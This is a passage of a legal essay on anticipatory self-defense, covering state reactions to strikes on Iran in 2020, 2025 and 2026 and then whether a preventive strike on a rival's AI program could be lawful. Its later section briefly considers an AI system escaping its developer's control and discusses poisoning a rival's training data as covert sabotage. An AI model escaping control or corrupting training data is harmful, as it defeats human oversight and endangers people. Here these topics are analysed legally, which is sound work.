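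Surveys of states' positions can also influence those positions. Chachko and Deeks opened their article by observing that "a growing number of States believe" force against an armed group abroad may be lawful if the host state will not act. In 2021 Naidu made nearly the same statement to the Arria meeting, then added his condition about sponsorship. India's lawyers probably took the sentence from the article. Naderi complains of this kind of circular citation, but here a non-Western government seems to have joined in.

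### Reactions to the killing of Soleimani

Governments divided over the 2020 strike largely along political lines. According to ULB's *The Crisis Between Iran, Iraq and the United States in January* (2020), several NATO states expressed support for the United States. Iran, Iraq, Syria, China and Russia called the strike illegal, Mali appeared to have reservations, and many others only urged restraint.

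The statements supporting the killing of Soleimani contained little legal argument. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, said he would not lament Soleimani's death, but that remark did not address whether the United States could lawfully kill him. Britain, France and Germany condemned Iran's missile attack five days later (USIP 2020). That condemnation is hard to reconcile with accepting the American legal case, because Iran had used the same kind of justification.

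Iraq and Iran were the states most directly affected. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, Iraq protested a "serious violation" of its sovereignty.

### Reactions to the strikes on Iran

Large groups of states quickly condemned Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter by fifteen signatories, including a former Iranian ambassador, collects their statements. The Non-Aligned Movement denounced the attack as "unprovoked". The Organization of Islamic Cooperation, with 57 members, called it a flagrant violation of the Charter, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, called it a gross violation of international law.

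Adding up these memberships would be wrong because many states belong to two or three of the groups, and a bloc statement can conceal disagreement. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but accepts some pre-emptive strikes, and it announced that it had taken no part in the Shanghai group's statement. Azerbaijan was chairing the Movement in 2021 when it claimed a broad right to use force against armed groups. The statements also condemned one attack without explaining what kind of threat, if any, would have justified it.

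Most Western governments supported Israel politically. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself but did not discuss imminence. President Macron of France shared the aim of preventing Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, but said the American strikes had no legal basis.

In 2026, government reactions diverged further from legal opinion. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the February attack was unlawful, but mild or even friendly reactions from many governments. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Australia's support is hard to reconcile with its own published test, which requires an attacker to be "clearly committed" to an armed attack.

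Germany declined to judge the operation's legality. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that categorizing the attack under international law would have little effect, and that this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said international law "isn't the only framework" for assessing the situation. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, went furthest, acknowledging that the operation "does not comply with the norms" but calling it justified for the sake of global security.

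Spain was the first EU country to oppose the 2026 attack on Iran strongly and explicitly, and Italy later joined it in rejecting the attack's legality. France also criticized the legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. Britain told the Security Council that it had played "no role" in the strikes, according to L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* (2026). Russia denounced "armed aggression", and China demanded respect for Iran's sovereignty. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's strikes on its neighbors. Some governments that condemned the United States in 2026 had not condemned Russia in 2022, so opposition to the attack may be as political as support for it.

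### The argument that custom has shifted

The best evidence of a shift is how differently states responded to attacks in 1981 and 2026. In 1981 all fifteen members of the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing one Iraqi reactor. In 2026 the United States and Israel attacked a country's leadership and armed forces, and several governments with a strong record of defending international law would not call it illegal. The United States could veto any Council resolution condemning the 2026 attack, but governments could still condemn it individually.

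States also invoke self-defense far more often. Mexico counts at least 13 states that have reported operations beyond its reading of Article 51 since 2014, and it counts at least 78 times that states invoked the article between 2021 and January 2025. France, Belgium and Norway seem to have moved closer to the American view of armed groups. On this argument, the law is following what states do and tolerate, as customary law always has.

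States now widely accept that an armed group can commit an armed attack. This is a real change, but it does not concern how early the victim may respond.

The evidence for a wider standard on timing is much weaker. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice wrote that a new exception to the principle of non-intervention might modify custom if other states shared it "in principle". The test for an exception to the ban on force can hardly be easier. The Court also held that a state that breaks a rule but justifies its conduct under the rule's own exceptions tends to confirm the rule. Merz, Berendsen and Prévot did not share an American principle. Prévot's remark is evidence against a new rule, because he supported the operation while thinking it unlawful. The United States did not help its own case either, since its legal adviser declined to rely on imminence.

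### When silence counts

Most governments have said nothing about most strikes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that states' failure to react to a practice over time may show that they accept it, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Mexico argues that these conditions are rarely met for Article 51 letters. The UN does not send the letters to all members, and they are hard to find without the document number, so a small mission in New York may never learn that another government has claimed a new right. The Security Council left 22 of them undiscussed between 2020 and 2023. Mexico also reports that a few states, all of which have invoked the unwilling or unable test, have kept the subject off the agenda of the UN committee on the Charter since 2022. Those states can hardly cite other governments' silence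 as consent while blocking discussion in that committee.

This excuse does not apply to the war on Iran, because every government knew about it. Silence in 2026 is therefore better evidence of acquiescence than silence about a letter, but it is still ambiguous. A small state may keep quiet because it fears American tariffs or dislikes Iran. Most speakers at the 2021 meeting also declared that silence should not be taken as acquiescence, which makes it harder to treat their later silence as acceptance.

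### Whose views carry the most weight

In 1969 the International Court of Justice required practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" for a new custom to form quickly, and to include states "whose interests are specially affected". The United States and Israel might claim to be specially affected because they face attacks and use force often. Iraq and Syria, which both protested, have at least as strong a claim because the missiles landed on their territory. The International Law Commission noted in 2018 that the phrase does not refer to a state's relative power.

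Affected states take different positions, and some have taken different positions at different times. Iraq asked for help against Islamic State's bases in Syria in 2014, then objected to the American strike on its territory in 2020. It would probably accept a rule allowing force against a group that is attacking, but not one allowing an ally to kill a foreign general in Baghdad based on secret intelligence.

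### How high the bar is

Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggressive force as a peremptory rule, which states cannot agree to set aside. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only a later peremptory rule can modify such a rule, and the international community of states "as a whole" must accept the change. Acceptance by a handful of allies would fall far short of that requirement.

Supporters of contextual imminence can answer that they are interpreting self-defense, which has always limited the ban on force, rather than changing the ban. This is a fair defense of the Chatham House standard, which still requires a real attack that is about to become unstoppable. It is much less convincing for a right to destroy a weapon before anyone has decided to use it, because that right would allow most of what the ban was meant to prevent.

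An interpretation of the Charter needs general agreement among its parties. For example, Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Security Council decisions, but the Council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that reading because the Council had applied it consistently and UN members had generally accepted it. States have reached no similar agreement on imminence. Among the governments that have spoken clearly, a fair number accept force against an attack that is about to happen, though Mexico and Iran do not. Only three close allies have publicly adopted the wider list of factors for judging imminence, and even fewer states defend a right to strike before an attack is imminent.

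## Whether the law has bent to power or kept its limits

If powerful states have bent the law, the wording their lawyers use should have loosened since 2002. The table compares American statements from 2002, 2016, 2020 and April 2026 with Bethlehem's 2012 principles, a private text whose account of imminence governments later adopted. The 2020 column combines three documents on the Soleimani strike: Craft's letter, the White House notice to Congress and Ney's speech.

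| | 2002: White House strategy | 2012: Bethlehem | 2016: Egan | 2020: Soleimani strike | April 2026: U.S. State Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How near the attack must be | The threat may still be emerging | Imminent, with immediacy as one of five considerations | Same list, but only for the first strike on a group | Past attacks are enough | No new imminent attack needed while a conflict continues |
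| How specific the evidence | Time and place may be uncertain | Place and exact form may be unknown, given "a reasonable and objective basis" | Same as 2012 | Past attacks listed, no future one identified | Decades of Iranian conduct, no future attack identified |
| Against whom | "Rogue states" and terrorists | Armed groups | Armed groups | A state's general and allied militias | A state |
| What alternatives must be tried | None required, only a promise to weigh the consequences | Force only as a last resort | Force must be necessary | Force must be necessary (Ney) | No new test of necessity during a conflict |
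| Who judges | The state using force, after consulting allies | The state using force | The state using force | The state using force, on partly secret evidence | The state using force |

The table's last row has hardly changed, while the others have changed, but not steadily in one direction. Between 2002 and 2016 the wording mostly became stricter. Immediacy returned as a consideration, a state needed an objective basis for expecting an attack, and the new statements covered only armed groups. In 2020 and 2026 the target was a state again, and American lawyers no longer relied on imminence. The 2026 position on alternatives to force is looser than the one in 2002, when the administration did not claim that an old conflict removed the need to test necessity.

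### The case that power has bent the law

In *How the Expansion of "Self-Defense" Has Undermined Constraints on the Use of Force* (2023), Yale law professor Oona Hathaway began this argument with American politics. Congress had not approved a use of force since 2002, and courts usually refuse to decide whether a president may wage war. The president's own lawyers therefore write the theories of self-defense, and neither Congress nor the courts test them. In a related law review article, Hathaway (2023) added that claiming self-defense lets presidents "paper over weaknesses" in what Congress has authorized.

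She argues that each exception became the starting point for the next. In 2001 the United States claimed self-defense against al-Qaeda, and within months Britain, Canada, France, Australia, Germany, New Zealand and Poland had made similar claims in letters to the Security Council. American lawyers then extended the claim to groups in countries that were unwilling or unable to stop them, including Syria. On 18 June 2017 an American fighter shot down a Syrian air force jet that had bombed near the Syrian Democratic Forces, a coalition of militias partnered with the United States. The Pentagon called this "collective self-defense of Coalition partnered forces" and did not mention any Americans in danger. Article 51 covers attacks on members of the United Nations, but the Pentagon was claiming a right to defend a militia in Syria against the Syrian government.

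Other governments have borrowed the language. Turkey cited an "imminent terrorist threat" when it attacked Kurdish forces in northern Syria in 2019. President Putin claimed in February 2022 to be defending the "independent" regions of eastern Ukraine.

Most of these steps widened whom a state may fight or defend, not how early it may strike. Hathaway has less evidence on timing. She notes that the Obama administration withdrew the Bush-era legal opinions on torture but left in place those that John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote on the use of force. Comparing 1981 with 2026 is more useful. In Just Security, Finucane quotes an explanation of the 1981 vote to condemn the Osirak raid, in which the United States denied that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" could by itself justify force. Rubinstein's 2026 footnote about "rogue regimes" is very hard to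 reconcile with that.

Naderi calls circular citation the "snowball effect". Naderi's own work is open to the same complaint, since it calls the strict reading "incontrovertible" on the authority of a master's thesis, but the complaint fits official documents well. Rubinstein's footnotes on when a state may use force cite two of his predecessors, William Taft and Egan, and then Bethlehem, whom Egan had also cited. They cite no judgment of the International Court of Justice, although Taft's article was a reply to one. Bethlehem's sentence about missing details of a coming attack followed Lord Goldsmith's 2004 statement. Hathaway reports that lawyers widely trace Bethlehem's principles to talks between allied governments known as the West Point Group.

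The same governments then judge their own cases, and two of them can veto any Security Council resolution against themselves. Other powerful states can follow their example. "Every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available," Khachatryan wrote for the Center for International Policy about the 2026 war, naming China, Russia and India among the governments watching.

### The case that the limits have held

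Governments still defend almost every use of force as self-defense. According to *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, they very rarely give older reasons for war, such as profit, territory, debt or spite. President Trump said "I don't need international law" in January 2026, according to a letter by legal experts in Just Security. But his administration reported the Iran war to the Security Council and published a legal defense of it. By the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, offering such a defense tends to confirm the rule.

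Governments also hold back from the broadest claims their lawyers offer them. Marty Lederman, an American law professor, gives an example in *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* (Just Security, 2016). In October 2002 the Justice Department advised that the president could attack Iraq in self-defense even if the probability of an Iraqi attack "were relatively low". Five months later the administration went to war without relying on that argument. Finucane, a severe critic of the 2026 war, maintains that the United States has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defense. That is roughly true of its letters to the Council, but hard to reconcile with the 2002 Strategy.

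Weak claims of imminence have not lasted long. Shortly after the attack of February 2026, Trump claimed that Iran had been "going to attack first". Marco Rubio suggested that the danger was Iranian retaliation for an Israeli attack, then walked the remark back. By 2 March the administration was reporting to Congress without mentioning an imminent attack, and in April the State Department disclaimed the argument. Officials would have had less reason to abandon the claim if "imminent" already meant whatever they needed. But the theory they adopted instead is even less demanding, so the episode shows only that the word has kept some of its meaning.

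Sympathetic lawyers also raised legal objections. Michael Schmitt had been open to treating the June 2025 strikes as lawful anticipatory self-defense, but he and two colleagues wrote before the 2026 attack that a similar justification no longer existed.

Some governments also acted on their legal doubts. Ken Watkin collects examples in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, whose government had backed the aim of denuclearizing Iran, later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". Britain cited international law in refusing to support the attack, and then opened its bases only for "specific and limited defensive action" against missile sites firing at Iran's neighbors. Watkin doubts that the distinction works, but Britain would not have bothered to draw it if it thought the law no longer mattered.

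Scholars do not make customary law, and neither they nor the allies who had doubts stopped the war. But this evidence suggests that most lawyers and many governments still recognize the legal limit.

### Goldsmith and Bethlehem in 2016

In April 2016, days after Egan's speech, Jack Goldsmith and Daniel Bethlehem argued over whether the Obama administration had abandoned the Bush doctrine or just reworded it. Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bush, wrote in *Obama's Embrace of Bush's Preemption Doctrine* (2016) that Egan had adopted the doctrine "in all but name". He compared Egan's five considerations with a largely overlapping list by Yoo, who had wanted lawyers to weigh the probability of an attack, the chance that this probability would grow while the window to act closed, the practicality of diplomacy and the size of the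 harm. Goldsmith thought Egan's principle was, if anything, broader, because it was not confined to weapons of mass destruction. In Time he described the Bush doctrine as the one "that justified the invasion of Iraq", though he soon acknowledged that the Bush administration had not pleaded self-defense for that war.

Bethlehem replied in Lawfare's *Not By Any Other Name* that the drafters of the 2002 Strategy had "invented new language", which suggested that Washington was unilaterally leaving established law. He explained that allied lawyers had tried to talk their American colleagues out of this, and that his principles were an attempt to return to a framework everyone could recognize, with force as a last resort. He was right that it matters whether a state asks others to share a test or announces its own. But his account also confirms that American lawyers took part in the discussions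 behind the text Egan later cited as authority, which helps Naderi's argument.

Two days after his first post, Goldsmith replied in *Sometimes a Name is Only a Name* (2016) that Bush's officials had also claimed to follow the old framework. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, had cited Daniel Webster and warned against acting first "without exhausting other means, including diplomacy". Taft had required "overwhelming evidence of an imminent threat". Both statements are stricter than the Strategy that Rice and Taft were defending and the State Department's position in 2026.

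Lederman instead drew the line at whether the target had already attacked. Unlike Egan, Bush's lawyers claimed a right to strike states and groups that had never attacked. Goldsmith (2016), in *More on Obama v. Bush on Preemption*, replied that the Obama administration had bombed the Khorasan Group, which had never attacked the United States, before its plot reached what the Pentagon's spokesman called the "execution phase". The administration had also continued the Stuxnet cyberattacks, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Lederman counted the Khorasan Group as part of al-Qaeda, which had attacked the United States, but his post did not discuss Stuxnet.

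Bethlehem read the texts more accurately, but Goldsmith better understood what they could be used to justify, because nothing in the five considerations stops a huge possible harm from outweighing a low probability. Goldsmith also correctly predicted that future presidents would borrow Obama's wording rather than Bush's. In 2026 Rubinstein cited Egan and Bethlehem and not the 2002 Strategy, but he relied mainly on Egan's sentence about continuing conflicts and insisted that Iran had attacked first. Even then, the United States would not base its case for war on a right to strike a state that had never attacked.

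### "Illegal but legitimate" and self-preservation

In March 2026, the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen asked in Just Security why so many governments had tolerated a war that most international lawyers thought unlawful, and suggested two explanations. They had regarded the June 2025 campaign as a response to an ongoing armed attack, but found the 2026 campaign harder to justify.

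Governments may have treated the war against Iran as "illegal but legitimate". The Belgian foreign minister's view that the operation broke the norms but was justified closely matches this argument. Supporters of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorized, also used it, saying the bombing was legitimate because it aimed to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Shany and Cohen think Iran had lost its standing with many governments by massacring thousands of protesters in January 2026 and threatening its neighbors.

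The other is a return of the "right of self-preservation", a nineteenth-century doctrine that put a state's survival before its legal duties. On the conventional account, the *Caroline* principles limited this right and the Charter replaced it. Shany and Cohen suspect that it survived implicitly, for example in the ICJ's remark about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence". They know of no other modern state that has worked to destroy another as openly and for as long as Iran has worked to destroy Israel, and they blame the Security Council for leaving Israel to face this alone. They nevertheless call the right's return "highly problematic", because any government could abuse it.

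A government that calls a war illegal but legitimate admits the breach, so the rule survives on paper. A self-preservation exception would suspend the rule whenever a state decides that its existence is at stake, and Putin could claim that about Ukraine. Neither idea is evidence that Article 51 now permits more than it did.

In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Dannenbaum and Hamilton (2026) accept that states often change custom by breaking it, but only when the state breaking the rule proposes a new rule for all states. They argue that the United States and Israel did not do this, because they defined no doctrine that they would let other states use. They add that the two states could not blame a veto for keeping them from the Security Council, because they would not have won the nine votes a resolution needs.

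Watkin thinks this defense of the existing rules ignores the UN's failure to deal with Iran. He would change how lawyers interpret the law. A state in a continuing conflict would not have to show that a new attack is imminent, but it would have to keep showing that its force is necessary and proportionate. This standard is more demanding than Rubinstein's theory. Watkin defends the campaign as part of an older conflict, but he concedes that Washington's shifting explanations make it vulnerable under his standard.

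### The observation that would settle it

One test, suggested by Dannenbaum and Hamilton's objection, is whether governments that claim a wider right accept the same claim from an opponent. Suppose Iran saw American bombers arriving at a base in the Gulf, destroyed them on the runway, and wrote to the Security Council that the conflict had never ended and this was its last chance to act. If Washington and its allies replied that the bombers had come for an exercise, they would be disputing the facts but accepting the rule, and power would have changed the law for everyone. If they replied that no state may attack on such grounds, they would be holding Iran to a limit they had ignored themselves, and the limit would still be the law. The responses of governments with no stake in the conflict would count for more, particularly if they judged both sides' strikes the same way.

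Two episodes partly test whether the law still limits what states can claim, but neither is a clean test. Britain, France and Germany condemned Iran's missile strikes in January 2020, although Iran had relied on a past attack much as the United States had. Hathaway takes Putin's 2022 claim of self-defense over Ukraine as a sign of how flexible Article 51 has come to look, but she also reports that it met widespread skepticism, which suggests that the law still has limits. In both cases the objecting governments were mostly objecting to an adversary, and Russia's factual claims were so poor that states could reject them without reaching the legal question. A better test would be a self-defense claim from an unpopular government with good evidence.

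## Whether a preventive strike on an AI program could be lawful

Some strategists expect governments to start attacking one another's AI programs, as Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

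"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any government that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally air or missile strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors think bombing is "likely unnecessary" and deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare their paper to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, which analyzed nuclear war without recommending it.

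The chapter on deterrence by Hendrycks and colleagues does not mention the UN Charter or address an important difference between nuclear deterrence and threatening a rival's AI program. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which self-defense may permit, but a state that threatens to bomb a data center is threatening to use force first. Under the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, threatening to bomb a rival's data center is unlawful if bombing it would be. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be "common knowledge", which could amount to such a threat.

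### One strike under five standards

Suppose A and B are rival nuclear-armed states that have never fought each other. A company in B is training a new model at the country's largest data center, in a thinly populated province. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and the most advanced models require thousands of specialized chips. A's spies conclude that the model might be able to do AI research by itself and so lead to superintelligence. B has threatened nobody, the two states have no treaty about AI, and their diplomats are due to meet next month. A bombs the site, killing sixty engineers and guards, and tells the Security Council that it acted in self-defense.

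A and B have never fought. If they had fought last year and stopped without a settlement, A could copy the American argument of April 2026 and claim that a strike needed no new justification.

On the strict reading of Article 51, the strike is unlawful because B has not begun an armed attack. Yoram Dinstein's concept of interceptive self-defense would not justify it either, because it requires an attacker that has irrevocably committed itself, and B can stop training at any time and has not decided to attack anyone.

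The strike also fails the *Caroline* standard. A may call its need "overwhelming", since it fears for its survival. But the need was not "instant", because A had time to study the project and plan a raid, and A still had a "choice of means", beginning with next month's meeting. Thomas Oakley's looser reading of Webster does not help A, because it still requires a threatened or actual armed attack or its equivalent, and B has neither threatened nor committed one.

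The Chatham House Principles allow force only against an attacker with both the intention and the capability to attack. State B has shown no intention to attack, and its unfinished AI model does not yet give it the capability. A strike by state A would be unlawful even if A could prove that this was its last chance to stop the project.

Bethlehem wrote his principles for armed groups, so A would first have to explain why they apply to a state that it can deter and negotiate with. If they do apply, his five considerations come out as follows:

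| Consideration | What A can show | Does it favor the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | A model in training, and no date for an attack | No |
| Probability of an attack | Forecasts about the technology, but nothing about B's plans | No |
| Concerted pattern of armed activity | None | No |
| Likely scale and harm | Possibly the end of A's independence | Strongly |
| Later chances to act with less harm to bystanders | B may hide or disperse the work, but A can still try talks or cyber sabotage | Unclear |

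The strike probably fails this test too, because A cannot show the intention to attack that Bethlehem's footnotes require. But a government applying the test may let the scale of a feared attack outweigh every other factor on the list, so A's lawyers would probably choose it if they wanted a standard with some acceptance among governments.

The 2002 National Security Strategy is the only one of the five that would readily allow the strike, because it covered threats that were still emerging. But it was aimed at enemies that supposedly could not be deterred, so A cannot simply apply its reasoning if B is a cautious nuclear power. Other states also never accepted the doctrine as law. Relying on it would set a dangerous precedent for the United States, which leads the world in AI, because a rival could use it to justify bombing an American data center.

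### A capability without a date

B's data center is a capability that might, once the model is finished, help B design weapons or break into A's military networks, but someone in B would still have to build the weapons and order an attack. The ICJ would not treat possession of nuclear weapons alone as an unlawful threat, and a half-trained model is further from an attack than a finished warhead. A's motive is also close to the "perceived security interests" that, under *Armed Activities*, cannot justify force beyond the limits of Article 51.

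In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, similarly thought it "extremely unlikely" that China's development of AI would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States or even to a use of force. (Gary Corn is not the Geoffrey Corn who defended the 2026 war on Iran.) Their view carries extra weight because they were looking for lawful ways to slow China down.

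State A cannot even claim that State B is breaking the law by building the system. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025), finds that the UN Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law all do little to regulate how states prepare for war in peacetime, especially when they use new technology. Massing ammunition along a border may count as an illegal threat of force, but training a model would be hard to classify as one. Lubin thinks this gap is dangerous and that military AI may need its own treaty. If B broke such a treaty, A might have a legal complaint, but the breach would still not be an armed attack.

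Nobody knows when the danger would arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50 percent chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many people now expect this within a decade and a few think it has already happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for an earlier milestone, AI that can automate AI research.

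None of these is a forecast of an attack. For A's fear to come true, B must finish a superintelligent system, keep control of it, use it to get a weapon that A cannot counter, and decide to use that weapon. If A gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is about 24 percent. A lawyer who relied on the earliest forecast would have to explain why the later ones were wrong. The lawyer could also have made the same argument last year.

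A state's last chance to act is also hard to date. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that there are no clear red lines. Many people would draw one where AI systems begin to improve themselves, but he expects even that to happen gradually, and a government could increase its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response.

*Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (Grimal and Pollard, 2022) proposes letting an AI system authorize force against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. A state must currently show that force is already the last resort. Under the proposed test, a system running in 2021 could work out whether force would be the last resort against an attack predicted for 2029, and the state could act early if that would do less harm than waiting. Grimal and Pollard accept that the law does not generally allow this and that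 today's systems cannot predict every outcome.

A's strike would fail even Grimal and Pollard's test, which begins with a threat of force that violates Article 2(4) and presents a "clear and present danger". It would also be strange for A to rely on their proposal, because A would need roughly the kind of AI it wants to stop B from building. Other governments could hardly check the result, since Grimal and Pollard expect people to rely on predictions they cannot explain.

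### The best case for the strike

A's best argument is the last-window argument the State Department made about nuclear weapons in 2026. The department argued that the last effective chance to protect civilians comes before a hostile government gets the weapon. A could claim that this reasoning applies better to superintelligence than to a bomb.

The usual answer to the nuclear version of this argument is that a state can still deter an enemy that has the bomb, as the United States has deterred China since 1964. Superintelligence might take that option away. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that could reveal the location of nuclear submarines, find every mobile launcher or make missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. If B had such tools, A could no longer deter it with nuclear weapons.

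A might also have little time to act. If AI systems did AI research ten times as fast as people do, they would make a decade of progress in a year. A government that waited for proof could go from rough equality to helplessness in that time.

B's own choices could also close the window. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage is stable only while governments can see and reach one another's projects. They probably can now, because the most advanced training takes many thousands of chips. If B learned to spread training across hundreds of small sites, though, A might never find them all. B would then have what Oakley calls "strategic immunity", and he thinks force can be justified when a state is close to gaining it.

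This argument is serious, and evidence that B intends to attack could make it strong. If A had intercepted an order from B's president to disable A's nuclear forces as soon as the model was ready, A could also plausibly claim that waiting would leave it defenseless. A would then come close to meeting the Chatham House test, although B could still object that an unfinished model cannot attack anyone.

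### What the argument leaves out

Without such an order, A is guessing at B's intentions. B might want superintelligence to cure diseases, get rich or protect itself from A. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. Even a state that gained a decisive advantage might not use it, and Delaney suggests that subduing a rival could cost more than trading with it.

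Delaney also doubts that nuclear deterrence would fail so easily. Governments can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and a disarming attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still expose the attacker to ruinous retaliation. Rendall and his colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures. If these skeptics are right, A's case loses the main feature that made it stronger than the nuclear one.

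Part of A's fear is that a system could escape B's control and harm A against B's wishes, but such an accident would not be an armed attack by B. A would do better to plead necessity, as Hungary did over its dam in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, where the ICJ was willing to call a distant but certain peril imminent. That plea would probably fail too, because under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory rule such as the ban on aggressive force.

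The raid might not work, either. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and B can keep copies anywhere. Bombing the site would destroy chips and interrupt the training, but the saved copies and the knowledge of engineers elsewhere would survive. Since chips are scarce and expensive, A would probably gain some time. Israel and the United States faced a similar problem in June 2025, when Iran could move its enriched uranium, although it could not copy it.

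A also has more time for diplomacy than the last-window argument implies. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes three to five times as long to build underground as on the surface, which adds several years, and rivals could sabotage the construction. If B tries to protect its program this way, A will know long before it loses the chance to strike. (Training spread over many small sites would give less warning.) They also think the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, and they propose off-switches that both sides control. A would have to try such measures, or show that they were hopeless, before it could call force necessary.

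The harm to civilians could be large because the same building may run the model for millions of ordinary users. For this reason, Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services and to put data centers far from cities. Once A started bombing, the *jus in bello*, the law on how wars are fought, would also apply. A could then attack only if the site made an effective contribution to military action. A company's research center might not qualify unless B's armed forces used it or planned to.

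If the strike was unlawful, A would have committed an armed attack on B, another nuclear-armed state, which could then lawfully defend itself with necessary and proportionate force.

### Sabotage below the threshold of force

A could also try to slow B down without bombing it. In their Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to train its AI systems (data poisoning). They think data poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. If they are right, A would not need to claim self-defense, so the imminence requirement would not apply.

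The main obstacle is then the rule against intervention in another state's affairs. As Corn and Jensen explain, the ICJ has required that the act be coercive and that it concern a matter the target state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to develop AI seems to be such a matter, at least without a treaty, so the dispute is about coercion. They think coercion depends on the intended result. An operation may be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's conduct or deprive it of a protected prerogative, while a narrower one might not be.

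This distinction creates a problem for the standoff that Hendrycks and his colleagues describe. If state A secretly plants errors that make state B's model worse, B's government feels no pressure because it does not know about the sabotage, though it may still have lost a choice it was entitled to make. If A lets B know that the sabotage will continue until B gives up its project, A is plainly trying to coerce B. Deterrence requires the open threat, which is harder to defend.

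Lawyers also disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. Lubin, who calls the scope of that rule hotly contested, quotes Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in March 2020 that there did not appear to be a rule making every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace illegal. The French defense ministry's 2019 paper on cyber operations takes a stricter view of intrusions into French systems. The United States might therefore consider an act of data poisoning lawful even if France considered it unlawful.

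State A also could not usually defend sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that the law permits in response to another state's wrongdoing. Corn and Jensen found that China's AI research is in most cases not a wrong against the United States, so the sabotage would have to be lawful without that justification.

More destructive sabotage would raise the question of Article 51 again. Hendrycks and his colleagues mention attacks on a data center's cooling systems and on nearby power plants. If A's hackers burned out the chips or wrecked a power plant, the damage would resemble that of a bomb. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen note that no state has claimed so. Such sabotage would probably need the same justification as the air strike, and that justification would fail for the same reasons.

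### The draft treaty's Article XII

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would include a right to strike. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s.

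Article XII of the draft allows parties to take "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and states that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions". To act, a party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working on superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to.

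The draft applies "imminently" to research, whereas in every version of anticipatory self-defense the term applies to an armed attack. The draft's description of superintelligence as a "threat to global security" is closer to Article 39 of the Charter, which assigns threats to the peace to the Security Council.

The treaty would set some real limits on the use of force. Force would be a last resort, and except in emergencies a party would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It could not seize territory or change a regime, and would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The Trump administration accepted no comparable limits when it went to war with Iran in 2026. But under the treaty, a party could strike without prior approval. The treaty's Executive Council would review the strike afterward, and its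 first members would be the United States and China, the two governments best able to carry out such a strike.

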